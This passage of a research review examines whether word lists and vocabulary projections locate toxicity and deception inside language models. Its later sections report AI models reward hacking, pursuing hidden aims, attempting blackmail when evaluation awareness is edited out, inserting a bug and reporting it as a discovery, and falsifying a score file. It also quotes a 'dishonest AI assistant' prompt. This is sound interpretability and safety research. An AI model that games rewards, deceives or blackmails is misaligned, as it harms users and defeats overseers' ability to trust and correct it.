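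### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this account on GPT-2 and three larger models. They trained a probe for each model and took the 256 neurons closest to it. From these, they used GPT-4o to select the neurons with at least one toxic word among their top ten tokens. This second step is much like the vocabulary test that someone editing a model would run with a word list.

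The researchers used activation patching to measure the neurons' importance. They recorded each neuron's average activation in the DPO-trained model, then ran the original model with the selected neurons fixed at those averages. If DPO works by lowering these neurons' activations, patching them should reduce toxicity about as much as DPO does.

| Model | Share of DPO's effect from the 256 neurons | Neurons with a toxic top token | Share of DPO's effect from those |
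|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23.9% | 59 | 19.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.1% | 7 | 2.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.5% | 3 | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.5% | 14 | 0.6% |

The vocabulary test worked best in GPT-2, the model the earlier studies used. Fewer than a quarter of the 256 neurons the probe found there have a toxic top token, but those neurons produced most of the group's effect. In Mistral, the neurons with toxic top tokens produced almost none of the effect, so choosing neurons by their top tokens would have discarded nearly everything useful that the probe found.

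The words can't be the whole problem, since even the 256 neurons explain only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. These percentages measure the neurons' role in DPO's effect, not in toxicity generally. DPO might leave a neuron almost as active as before, in which case patching it would change little, even if deleting it would change a lot. The shares also don't simply add up. In Mistral, tens of thousands of active neurons push towards toxicity and were made less active by DPO, but patching all of them explained only about 1.6% of the effect, less than patching the 256 did.

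### Four ways to become less toxic

Most of DPO's effect comes from small changes spread over all the feed-forward neurons. Yang and colleagues measured each neuron's contribution to toxicity as its activation times the projection of its value vector onto the probe's direction. DPO lowered this contribution in 52% to 58% of the neurons and raised it in the rest.

A contribution can decrease in four ways, because either number can be positive or negative. The activation functions in these models let small negative values through, and a neuron with a negative activation adds the reverse of its value vector. Here is an invented example of each case.

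| Value vector points | Activation before and after | Contribution before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity (+1) | 0.5, then 0.4 | 0.5, then 0.4 |
| Towards toxicity (+1) | −0.1, then −0.2 | −0.1, then −0.2 |
| Away from toxicity (−1) | 0.5, then 0.6 | −0.5, then −0.6 |
| Away from toxicity (−1) | −0.1, then 0 | 0.1, then 0 |

Each neuron contributes 0.1 less after training. A search for toxic words among the top tokens could find only the neurons that point towards toxicity. For the others, the toxic words are at the bottom of the ranking, and when the researchers reversed some of these neurons' value vectors, swear words came to the top. In GPT-2, neurons like the one in the last row made up about half of those whose contribution fell.

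Patching all four groups lowered toxicity more than DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as much in Llama and Gemma. This is less surprising because the researchers had left out every neuron whose contribution DPO had raised. Still, it shows that the missing effect lies in the feed-forward neurons and that a search limited to a few hundred of them will miss most of it.

An editor can partly correct for this by reading both ends of the projection. That would reveal some of the anti-toxic neurons, but probably not the many thousands that each contribute very little.

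### Ten words and most of the neurons

Yang and colleagues used a word list differently in one of their edits. They averaged the embeddings of five swear words and subtracted the average for "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". They used the resulting direction to rank the neurons and decide whether to raise or lower each one's activation. Then they changed the activations of 60% of the neurons by 1%. The table compares this edit's toxicity scores with those from DPO and from the same edit guided by the probe.

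| | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Edit guided by the probe | 0.159 | 0.183 | 0.200 | 0.098 |
| Edit guided by ten words | 0.238 | 0.258 | 0.216 | 0.162 |

Edits based on a list of ten words worked less well than edits based on half a million labelled comments, but about as well as DPO. The ten-word edits also made the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences match the real text somewhat less closely.

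Toxic words seem much more useful for setting a direction than for choosing a few neurons to edit. A search for toxic words found only three neurons in Gemma, and patching them had almost no effect. But five such words helped set a direction that more than halved the model's toxicity.

Still, all five toxic words are profanity, and the toxicity scores come from Detoxify, which, like the probes, was trained on Jigsaw data. The researchers did not score threats or identity attacks separately, so the edit may have mainly affected swearing.

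Some evidence suggests that one direction is not enough to capture toxicity. Yang and colleagues broke down 128 toxic value vectors from GPT-2 into their main axes and found one for strong profanity, one for milder insults and one for sexual terms. About 74.7% of the value vectors they checked point towards toxicity on at least one axis and away from it on another, close to the 75% expected if the direction on each axis were random. For a typical neuron, pushing towards swearing seems to have little to do with pushing towards sexual language. Yang and colleagues went back to a single direction because, with these conflicts, they could not sort the neurons into coherent groups.

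### Deleting neurons and deleting directions

In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test. They trained probes in the same way, then switched off the 500 most toxic neurons. Toxicity scores fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B.

They conclude that other neurons can rebuild the toxic output. This is possible because each layer of GPT-2 Medium has 4,096 value vectors in only 1,024 dimensions, so the remaining vectors can almost always be combined to reproduce one that the editor has deleted. It is harder to establish whether the model uses such combinations, because the result would look the same if attention produced much of the toxic text or if the probe had picked the wrong neurons.

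Their own method, GLOSS, removes directions instead of neurons:

1. Run 500 pairs of toxic and harmless sentences through the model and record how the output of each feed-forward block differs between the two.
2. Extract the main axes of these differences at every layer, which gives a pool of candidate directions.
3. Project each candidate onto the vocabulary and calculate the share of its top tokens that appear on a list of bad words.
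4. Keep the candidates whose share is well above average, and reduce them to a small set of shared axes.
5. Remove those axes from the feed-forward weights, leaving the earliest layers alone.

The method draws candidate directions from sentences and uses the word list to choose among them. On Qwen3-8B, the complete method lowered the toxicity score from 0.452 to 0.253 and raised perplexity from 10.60 to 11.38. Without the word-list ranking, toxicity was 0.298 and perplexity 15.24. Removing the same number of random directions did not reduce toxicity. The word list thus helped the edit reduce toxicity further with less increase in perplexity, probably by rejecting candidates that represented a topic or noise.

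The word-list test would also reject a direction that separated polite contempt from ordinary politeness, because none of the top tokens would be bad words. Duan and colleagues note that a classifier's score or a sign of implicit bias could replace the list. Someone editing a model to target veiled hostility would need a replacement like these.

GLOSS assumes that layers share toxic directions. The directions found in some neighbouring layers are nearly identical, which supports this, but others differ enough to suggest several kinds of toxicity. The paper also argues from a test in which the researchers added 100 times a middle layer's toxic direction to the average vector in the first and last layers, and swear words appeared in the projections. This doesn't show that those layers use the direction, because projecting a sum gives the sum of the projections, so a large enough multiple of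 a direction that projects to swear words will produce them in any layer.

The readings also indicate in which layers words can guide an editor. In GPT-2, the main toxic direction reads as toxic words in layers 3, 13 and 14, but as single letters in layer 22 and as "and" and "the" in layer 23. In Qwen3-0.6B, it is readable in layers 7, 21 and 22, but not in layer 12 or in the first or last layer. A vocabulary test therefore does not always work best near the output.

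### Recognising toxicity and writing it

A neuron may be active during toxic text because it helps produce the text or because it detects toxicity. An editor may want to keep the neurons that detect toxicity, for example in a model that moderates a forum and has to recognise abuse.

Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Experts*, argue that many edits confuse the two. They tested how well the layers of several models classify comments as toxic, and found that the middle to late layers do this best. Their method, EigenShift, changes only the unembedding matrix, to avoid damaging those layers. It breaks the matrix into directions, compares the model's final vectors just before the model generates toxic and non-toxic tokens, and weakens the directions that are stronger before the toxic ones.

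On Llama 2, toxicity fell from 11.1% to 4.7%, while perplexity rose from 6.23 to 9.84. On Falcon, toxicity fell from 9.7% to 3.2% with little increase in perplexity. On GPT-2 XL, toxicity fell only slightly, from 8.8% to 8.0%.

One of the paper's success stories shows a problem with treating toxicity as a property of tokens. The unedited model continued a sentence about an alleged ringleader by reporting a sexual assault on a 15-year-old girl, using the specific word for the crime. Shaik and colleagues count this as toxic, although the sentence insults and threatens nobody. After the edit, the model wrote only that the men were allegedly involved in an "assault", which they present as a neutral alternative that keeps the meaning. But the edit made the crime report less precise. Under a written definition of toxicity that excluded factual reports of violence, the original sentence would not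 have counted as toxic.

Early layers also seem to matter. Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, studied 1,298 prompts that look fairly innocent but lead GPT-2 XL to toxic continuations. Using causal tracing, they scrambled the model's internal representation of the most toxic-looking phrase in each prompt, then restored the original internal state one place at a time and measured how much this raised the probability of the toxic continuation's first token. For most prompts, restoring feed-forward blocks in the first six of the model's 48 layers had the largest effect.

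Vocabulary projections are often unreadable in such early layers, so an editor searching for toxic words would probably not have looked there. But these layers may not be the right place to edit. Editing the layers that causal tracing identified reduced the share of toxic continuations from 62.9% to between 53% and 59%. One edit to several randomly chosen layers reduced it to 28.6%, though random edits also made the text less coherent. Causal tracing may simply find where the model processes the phrase that triggers the toxic text, which could be far from where it generates that text.

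### Defining toxicity by examples

An obvious way to avoid the gaps in a word list is to use examples of toxic text and no list at all. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, did this with 500 toxic and 2,000 harmless sentences from Jigsaw's data. Their method, AURA, treats every feed-forward neuron as a small toxicity detector and calculates its AUC, here the probability that it responds more strongly to a random toxic sentence than to a random harmless one. If the AUC is above 0.5, AURA multiplies the neuron's activation by

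$$1 - 2\,(\text{AUC} - 0.5)$$

which is 1 for a neuron at chance and 0 for a perfect detector. On Mistral 7B, this lowered the toxicity score from 0.380 to 0.173 and raised perplexity from 6.24 to 6.96.

Shaik and colleagues object that most of these detectors are barely better than chance. In Llama 3.1, 18.6% of neurons have an AUC above 0.5, but only 7.1% exceed 0.55. This matters less for AURA than for methods that switch neurons off, because AURA lets a neuron with an AUC of 0.51 keep 98% of its activation. A better objection is that AURA selects neurons that respond to toxic text, so it may weaken the model's ability to recognise toxicity as well as its tendency to write it.

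Examples can miss facets too. Suppose a neuron detects threats perfectly and responds to nothing else that separates toxic from harmless text. If threats make up a share $p$ of the toxic sentences, the neuron wins every comparison involving a threat and half of the others, so

$$\text{AUC} = p + \frac{1-p}{2} = \frac{1+p}{2}$$

and AURA multiplies its activation by $1 - p$. If 3% of the toxic sentences are threats, the neuron keeps 97% of its activation. A neuron that detects swearing equally well, in a dataset where 80% of the toxic sentences contain it, keeps only 20%. The edit thus reproduces the proportions of the dataset, just as an average over a word list reproduces the proportions of the list.

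One of the tests that Suau and colleagues used also relies on a word list, checking the model's completions for derogatory terms in HurtLex. On that test, AURA reduced the harm in Mistral by a factor of 1.2, compared with 2.2 on the classifier's score.

ProFS, the method GLOSS builds on, also starts from matched pairs of toxic and harmless sentences (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024, *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*). It subtracts the model's internal vector for the harmless sentence from the one for the toxic sentence, which cancels out whatever the two share. It then removes the part that reflects very common words, extracts the main axes of the remaining differences, and projects a few of them out of the feed-forward weights.

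In a middle layer of GPT-2, 500 examples produced a first axis of strong swear words and a second of milder ones, along with "stupid". The third axis contains "disclaimer", "opinion" and "statement", and the fourth contains "nation", "globalization" and "empire". Uppaal and colleagues interpret the swearing axes as toxicity and the others as context. That is reasonable here, but it shows that words can influence the result even in a method based on examples. An axis for veiled threats would also have no swear words, so someone reading its tokens could easily mistake it for a topic.

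More varied examples would help both methods, and sentences can represent implicit hate, which has no distinctive vocabulary. But an editor still has to check each facet separately, and the labels reflect the biases of the people who assigned them.

The next table summarises how far words decided each choice.

| Study | What defined toxicity | What words did |
|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues | Top tokens | Chose the neurons |
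| Lee and colleagues | Labelled comments | Confirmed the choice afterwards |
| Yang and colleagues, readable neurons | Labelled comments, then top tokens | Cut 256 neurons to between 3 and 59 |
| Yang and colleagues, ten-word edit | Ten words | Set the direction and ranked the neurons |
| Duan and colleagues | Sentence pairs | Filtered the candidate directions |
| Shaik and colleagues | A classifier's labels for generated tokens | Carried the label, one token at a time |
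| Das and colleagues | Perspective scores | Supplied the first toxic token as the target |
| Suau and colleagues | Labelled sentences | Served only in one of the tests |
| Uppaal and colleagues | Sentence pairs | Helped to interpret the axes |

### The selection argument

These results support a general argument against choosing parts of a model by their words:

1. A vocabulary test accepts a part of the model only if toxic words rank high in its projection.
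2. The projection treats that part as if it wrote straight to the output.
3. Some parts that contribute to toxic text work differently. They may act through later layers, or affect toxic words by pushing away from them.
4. A vocabulary test will therefore tend to miss those parts, and adding synonyms to the list won't help.
5. An edit confined to the parts that pass will leave some of the toxicity in place.

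The first premise is true by definition, and the second is true of the plain projection. The second is less true of the Jacobian lens, which accounts for the average effect of later layers but is noisy in early layers.

The third premise has decent support. The anti-toxic neurons that Yang and colleagues found are the clearest case, and the early layers of GPT-2 XL are another, though the tracing covered only one old model. Word lists are biased towards parts of a model with readable tokens, which are often but not always in the middle or late layers. In Gemma, for example, the neuron closest to the probe is in layer 4 of 26, and its top tokens are insults such as "idiot" and "moron".

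The conclusion has the least evidence behind it. Small sets of neurons explain little of DPO's effect whether an editor chooses them by their words or with a probe, so part of the failure comes from choosing so few. The probes also came from the last layer, so they share some of the same bias towards output. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would compare equal numbers of neurons chosen by words, by a probe from a middle layer and at random, and score each facet separately.

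### When the words are the harm

A defender of word lists can accept this argument and still reply that the parts of a model closest to the output are sometimes the right ones to edit. If the aim is to stop a children's homework assistant from swearing, the harm is the swear word itself, so the neurons that produce it are the correct target. Leaving the rest of the model alone is an advantage, because the assistant should still understand a child who reports being insulted.

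This is a good reply for profanity and for slurs that the model never needs to write, but only if the list is thorough. Perspective still found profanity in 32.3% of GPT-2's continuations with the ban list in place, presumably because the model could still produce offensive words that weren't on the list.

The reply mostly fails for threats and identity attacks. The ban list barely reduced threats, and a model can demean a group with words that no editor would list.

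## What deception word lists find inside a model

Words such as "trick" refer to deception, but using them is not in itself deceptive. An editor who searches for these words inside a model therefore assumes that when the model misleads someone, it also internally represents a word for what it is doing.

### Counting deception words in a model that cheats

The July 2026 paper that introduced the Jacobian lens, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried this on a model trained to cheat, which other researchers had built to study reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task, for example by writing code that passes a test but doesn't work. The paper compared four checkpoints, or saved versions, of the model.

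| Checkpoint | Training | Deception words in the readout |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Ordinary fine-tuning | Almost none |
| After documents | Fine-tuning on artificial documents that describe ways to cheat on coding tasks | Already common |
| After coding practice | Reinforcement learning on coding tasks, during which the model learned to cheat often and began to misbehave in other ways too | Most common |
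| After safety training | Further reinforcement learning, which fixed its behaviour in chat but not in longer coding tasks | Somewhat less common |

Each version received 40 ordinary coding requests. Half asked for a function for the user's own system and didn't mention tests. The other half showed a test and asked for code that passes it. The researchers applied the lens in the middle layers and counted how often the top ten tokens included "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly", "hidden" or a variant. They did this at the colon after "Assistant", at the word "I" (which they forced the response to begin with), and over the first 20 tokens of the model's own response. The signal was strongest at "I", and the table gives the counts there.

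One user wanted a function that checks credit card numbers. At the token "I", the baseline's top tokens included "code", "request" and "prompt". The other three versions showed "fake", "secretly", "fraud", "trick", "hidden" and "deliberately".

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a short summary of the paper, presents these words as evidence of the model's malicious goal. That is plausible, because all four versions processed the same text and so the prompts can't explain the difference. The words also didn't appear on requests unrelated to coding, which fits a model whose remaining misbehaviour is in coding.

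But the words were already common after training on the documents alone. Documents about cheating on coding tasks could raise the count by teaching a model to cheat, or just by teaching it to connect coding with cheating. The further rise during reinforcement learning is better evidence of a plan, because that stage rewarded cheating without adding documents that describe it.

Another experiment in the paper shows how a deception list could miss a deceptive model. The model had been trained to exploit biases in the programs that score AI answers and to hide that aim from users. For example, it tended to add chocolate to recipes because it had learned that the programs gave chocolate higher scores. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of its responses, even when the user had only asked for 17 times 23. It showed neither word for a version of the model without the hidden aim. Both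 words relate to what the model was hiding, but they don't belong on a list of words for deception, so someone who counted only "fake" and "trick" might have noticed nothing.

### Auditing the 28 words for evaluation awareness

The paper also uses a list to edit a model. In the test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. The model therefore has a motive and the material for blackmail. Early in the prompt, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model represented the situation as staged. The researchers wanted to know whether this representation was keeping the model from blackmail.

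They built the list from the top 20 tokens at every layer and position across six versions of the prompt. They kept 28 that, in their judgement, unambiguously showed recognition that the scenario was artificial. The paper prints all 28, so anyone can check them. This table groups them by word family and then by facet.

| Facet | Word family | Tokens | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificiality | simulation | simulation, simulate, simulator, simul | 4 |
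| Artificiality | fake | fake, faker, fak | 3 |
| Artificiality | fiction | fictional, fict | 2 |
| Artificiality | scenario | scenario, scenarios | 2 |
| Artificiality | artificial | artificial, artific | 2 |
| Artificiality | mock | mock, Mock | 2 |
| Artificiality | five families with one token each | dummy, sham, fals, hypoth, synth | 5 |
| Being tested | experiment | experiment, experiments, experimental, experi | 4 |
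| Being tested | benchmark | benchmark, bench | 2 |
| Being tested | evaluation | evalu | 1 |
| Being tested | testing | testing | 1 |

Artificiality accounts for 20 of the 28 tokens and 11 of the 15 families. The assignment of "scenario", "mock" and "dummy" is debatable because they can also refer to tests, but moving all three families would still leave artificiality ahead by 15 tokens to 13. The imbalance follows from the selection rule, which was to choose signs of artificiality. But something can be artificial without being a test, like a short story, or be a test without being artificial, like a driving test.

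The list doesn't include "test", the most obvious word for the second facet. The researchers may have found it too ambiguous, or it may not have reached the top 20.

Nine tokens are fragments, and some begin unrelated words, such as "experi" in "experience" and "simul" in "simultaneous". The paper reports that "fictional" also ranks highly when Claude plays a character, so removing it could affect role-play. The researchers read "fake" here as a sign that the model had noticed someone else's pretence, but in the previous experiment, where it was on the deception list, they read it as a sign that the model intended to deceive.

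Repeated forms such as "mock" and "Mock" matter less here than they would in an average, because the researchers removed the tokens' directions instead of averaging them. A near-duplicate therefore adds little to the edit and takes no weight from other words. Removing directions still doesn't make up for facets of the concept that the list leaves out.

### What removing the words did

The researchers removed the 28 directions from the middle layers at every position in the text. They ran each of the six prompts 30 times with this edit and 30 times without it.

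| Outcome | Unedited model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| States in its reasoning that the situation is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

Part of the fall from 71% to 3% follows from the method itself, since removing a token's direction should make that word rarer. But the edit did more than block the listed words, because the unedited model typically began by calling the situation "clearly a test of my ethics", and "test" isn't on the list.

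The blackmail attempts are stronger evidence, because no word on the list relates to blackmail. If the edit had no effect, the chance of all 13 attempts falling among the edited runs would be about 1 in 10,000, although this calculation treats the runs as independent and they come from only six prompts. The result supports the researchers' conclusion that evaluation awareness is one of the things that keep this model from blackmail in this scenario. In most of the edited runs the model still refused, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

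It is less clear which part of the list was responsible. The published comparison includes only the edited and unedited models. A third model with 28 unrelated directions removed would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model. Removing the eight testing tokens and, separately, eight of the artificiality tokens would show which group matters. Removing only "fake", "fals" and "sham" would also be useful, because a model may use the same directions to judge that an action is dishonest.

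The researchers took the words from readouts of the same six prompts they then used for the test. They judged the edit by what the model wrote rather than by another readout, which makes the test less circular. But the list is fitted to these prompts and may work less well in a different scenario.

In an appendix, the researchers tested a list of two words, "fictional" and "simulation". The score is their average log-probability in the lens minus that of 100 unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar". It was usually higher (AUC 0.853) at the points where another interpretability method, which turns internal vectors into written descriptions, found unspoken evaluation awareness. Rewriting test prompts to look like real use lowered the average score on all eleven sets of tests, and the drop was statistically significant on eight.

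Donnelly and colleagues got a worse result with a different kind of test. Their model adds a section sign to its response when it believes someone is testing it. They tried a readout from Anthropic's work and got a median AUC of 0.531, barely above chance, while their own longer word list reached 0.717. The section sign mostly followed features of exam questions, such as a strict answer format. It had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the original model's remarks that a prompt looked like a test question, but −0.09 with its remarks that someone seemed to be evaluating its behaviour. A multiple-choice chemistry question contains nothing fictional or simulated, so we would expect words for artificiality to miss its resemblance to an exam.

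### Practised behaviour may bypass the words

The researchers warn that misbehaviour could bypass these representations if a model has practised it enough. They base this on what happens with ordinary skills. In one example Anthropic describes, they gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, chose Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, which shows that writing in the language, unlike naming it, did not depend on the word's direction.

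A model rewarded in training for thousands of misleading answers may likewise produce the next one much as it produces Spanish, without representing a word for what it is doing. An edit that removes "trick" and "secretly" would then not change the habit. The researchers add that a plan may also not appear in the readout if its key concept has no single-token name. They recommend the lens as one monitoring tool but say they aren't comfortable claiming it is sufficient.

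### Features labelled as secrecy

An editor can replace token directions with features whose labels mention deception. Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) did this with Qwen3-4B in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that imitates a feed-forward block but passes the computation through labelled features, so researchers can trace how one feature influences another.

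Lim and colleagues used 100 prompts that gave the model a random string and told it, in various wordings, to keep the string hidden. The user then asked for the string, and they counted the response as deceptive if the model withheld it. To find the features responsible, they started from prompt words such as "private", "hidden" and "confidential", followed the connections towards the output, and noted features related to concealment, secrecy or negation. They kept a feature if strengthening or reversing it flipped the model's behaviour.

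The search produced a table of 112 features, or 108 without duplicates. Of the 112 labels, 53 contain "secret", "secrecy" or a related form. Two mention deception, and none mentions lying or falsehood.

Lim and colleagues then steered the ten most frequent features on the same 100 prompts. Weakening them made the model reveal the string in every case where it had originally withheld it. (The formula subtracts five times a feature's activation, which reverses the feature instead of just switching it off.) Strengthening them was much less effective. The model withheld the string in 21% of the cases where it had originally revealed it, but revealed it in 50% of the cases where it had originally withheld it. The second result is odd for features that are supposed to promote withholding, and suggests that strong steering partly just disrupts the model.

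Two features, labelled "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", were enough to produce most of the effect. Weakening this pair turned 100% of withheld strings into revealed ones, compared with an average of 45.8% for the 28 possible pairs of the other eight features. For strengthening, the figures were 17.3% for this pair and 3.7% for the others. Because the comparison pairs are also secrecy features, these results show which secrecy features are strongest, but not what unrelated features would do.

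The bigger problem is that the definition treats keeping a secret as deception. Someone who keeps a password private at the owner's request isn't deceiving anybody, unless they pretend not to know it. The study found features that help the model obey an instruction to keep a secret, and such obedience is at most part of the concealment facet. An edit that weakened these features would make a bank's assistant leak account details, and there is no evidence that it would stop the assistant from lying.

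### Lies without the labelled features

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested features labelled as deception on actual lies. They adapted a party game in which most players belong to one team and a hidden leader belongs to the other. The model received a transcript of five invented rounds and the start of a sixth. In the sixth, it was the hidden leader, and the other players demanded to know which side it was on. Admitting the truth would probably lose the game. All 38 models they tested lied at least once.

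For Gemma 2, they looked up sparse autoencoder features whose automatic labels mentioned deception and checked whether these were active when the model lied. Features for "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", political falsehoods and misinformation in the news were inactive in most examples. Only one, for secrecy, responded reliably. (An appendix calls some of the inactive features "consistently flagged", which may refer to the keyword search that found them.)

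Then they steered more than 100 features in Llama 3.3 70B, in a version of the game with snails and slugs. The model still claimed to be a snail when it was the leader of the slugs, whether the feature for "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was at its minimum or its maximum. Steering a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas. We would expect this if the labels describe what a text is about, since a topic feature can control whether the model mentions bananas but not whether its statements are true.

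There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three features at once sometimes prevented the lie, but it made the text barely coherent. Strengthening a feature representing people who fall for trickery could make the model lie when it otherwise hadn't. Strengthening one labeled "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions, but nobody searching for deception words would have picked that feature.

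The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. DeLeeuw and colleagues ran between 2 and 30 trials per model, told the models to play ruthlessly to win, and call their findings preliminary. The game's rules also discuss deception, so even a feature that only tracks deception as a topic might have responded to them. This makes the inactive features hard to interpret without knowing which parts of the text the researchers checked.

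In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels and compared all the features on 149 prompts about insider trading. The overall pattern separated responses in which the model made an illegal trade from those in which it refused, but making an illegal trade isn't in itself a lie. The features with the largest differences concerned securities regulation, financial transactions, code for executing trades and quantity fields in data. A response that places an order naturally contains more of these, so the differences may only show that the model was trading.

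### Starting from the false answer

Another way to avoid labels is to make a model answer falsely and see what changes. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to judge factual statements as true or false under three prompts. The neutral prompt only described the task, the truthful one told the model to be honest, and the deceptive one began "You are a dishonest AI assistant and must always be deceptive" and asked for an incorrect judgement.

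Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on simple statements fell from 97% under the truthful prompt to 10% under the deceptive one, and Gemma 2 9B's fell from 98% to 16%. Mistral 7B's fell only from 96% to 92%, although Long and colleagues write that all the models readily complied. For Llama and Gemma, the researchers averaged each sparse autoencoder feature's activation under each prompt and ranked the features by how much the average changed. The overall shift was largest around layer 16 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. Some features were active almost exclusively under one of the two instructions.

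This method can find features that a search using deception words would miss. It could also show how much a word list misses, if someone projected the features that changed most onto the vocabulary and counted how many of their top tokens are on the list. Long and colleagues ranked the features only by how much they changed and didn't test whether altering any of them changes the model's answers.

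The comparison has a confound because the deceptive prompt contains the words "dishonest" and "deceptive". The features could be responding to those words, to the request for a wrong answer, or to the act of giving one. The neutral prompt produced nearly the same features as the truthful prompt, which adds "honest" and "truthful", so mentioning honesty isn't enough to cause a large shift, but mentioning dishonesty might be. The false answers also don't mislead anyone, because the person receiving them asked for them.

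### The model's plan or the topic

When "fraud" or "secretly" appears in a readout, the model may be representing deception as a topic or its own plan to deceive. Removing the directions for these words could make the model more honest if the words track a plan, but would mainly make it worse at discussing and recognising fraud if they track the topic.

The best evidence for the plan comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a bug in a large program, so it decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "fake" on the word "add", before the model had written anything related to deception. In another, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file that held the score, and the lens showed "manipulation" as it typed the false numbers. Nothing in the text immediately around these points suggested deception.

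But the same study has good evidence that deception words can appear because deception is the topic. When Claude Opus 4.5 read invented search results planted to mislead it, the lens showed "fake", "false" and "fraud". The model was the target of that deception, but we couldn't tell this from the readout alone. Mentioning a concept can also be enough to make its word appear, and telling the model to ignore the concept doesn't fully suppress the word. A system prompt that forbids deception could therefore put deception words into the readout of an honest model. In a third test of Opus 4.6, "hiding" appeared before a tool had returned the wrong result that the model later covered up. The model had nothing to cover up yet, and the researchers connect the word with a system prompt that described tool use as private.

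A third possibility is that the words are part of a check on the model's own behaviour. A model that represents "fraud" while forging an approval may be registering that the act is wrong, and removing the word could then make its behaviour worse. When Anthropic's researchers removed the words for ethics from the model they had trained to state ethical principles, it lost much of its improvement in honesty. Removing 63 such words also raised the deception score of a model without that training from 0.38 to 0.48, on a scale from 0 to 1, in a test where the system prompt secretly told the model to mislead users. In a second test, about fabricated software bugs, removing 176 such words left that model's score unchanged at 0.25.

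The topic reading has more support as a general account. It explains why the words appear when someone else is deceiving, and why steering features with deception labels mostly failed to stop lies. The plan reading remains plausible for particular cases such as the invented bug. For someone editing a model, the distinction matters more than the length of the list, because if a list picks out the topic of deception, adding synonyms for "fraud" won't make it pick out a plan to deceive.

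### Controls that would separate them

Most of the experiments compare deception with ordinary text, so the topic changes along with the plan to deceive. A better control keeps the topic fixed. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of deception probes, uses models that each have a hidden goal. Each model answers questions about its own goal, which it may falsely deny, and about the other models' goals, which it can honestly deny. The probe separated lies from honest denials with an AUC of at least 0.8 for every model but one. The AUC for the exception, a model that deliberately does badly at maths, rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the previous turn contained a prompt that triggers the hidden behaviour. Researchers could test a word list in the same way.

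A study can also measure deception without using deception words. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) uses 16 pairs of customer records, in which one customer is entitled to something and the other isn't. Under instructions that encourage deception, "no" is a lie to the first customer and the truth to the second. The study uses the Jacobian lens to track the scores of "yes" and "no". If, for the entitled customer, "yes" scores higher than "no" while the model reads the question but lower when it starts to answer, the model has represented the truth and then departed from it. This pattern is closer to what lying consists of than the appearance of the word "trick" is.

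Even a reliable preference for the false answer doesn't prove a plan to mislead. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. The program will trade and conceal the trade a quarter of the time, although it has no goal of misleading anyone. Shkolnikov therefore compares falsehoods that bring a benefit with falsehoods that don't. Denying a trade that took place protects the profit, while admitting to one that never happened gains nothing. A model that favours both kinds equally has a problem with accuracy. If it favours only the first kind, the benefit of misleading someone is probably part of the cause.

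The next table applies these ideas to a list of deception words. The first five rows are about how strongly the words appear in a readout, and the last is about an edit.

| Comparison | If the words track the model's plan | If the words track the topic |
|---|---|---|
| A lie about the model's own goal and an honest denial of another model's goal | Stronger for the lie | About equal |
| An honest warning about fraud and an ordinary honest text | About equal | Stronger for the warning |
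| A model trained on documents about cheating by other systems, which doesn't cheat itself, and a baseline | About equal | Stronger for the trained model |
| A falsehood that brings an advantage and one that doesn't | Stronger for the first | About equal |
| A listener who doesn't know the truth and one who does | Stronger for the first | About equal |
| The model before and after an editor removes the words' directions | Fewer lies afterwards | Less talk of deception afterwards, but as many lies |

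The test in the third row would resolve most of the doubt about the cheating model, whose deception words appeared as soon as it had learned from the documents. If the model lies more often after the edit in the last row, the words were probably part of what had kept it from lying.

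## Testing whether the edit reached the concept

An edit can remove exactly what its word list measures and still leave most of the concept in place. The classic example is research on gender bias in word embeddings, where two teams defined a word's bias by how far its vector leaned along the direction from "she" to "he". One team removed this direction from the vectors of all words that aren't gendered by definition. The other trained new embeddings that concentrated gender information in a single number, which users could drop. Both methods greatly reduced bias by that definition.

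Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked for the bias without using the gender direction. They took the 1,000 words that were originally most biased, half towards each gender, and sorted their vectors into two clusters. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested it on the other 4,000. Guessing would give 50% accuracy in both tests.

| Test | First method, before and after | Second method, before and after |
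|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9%, then 92.5% | 100%, then 85.6% |
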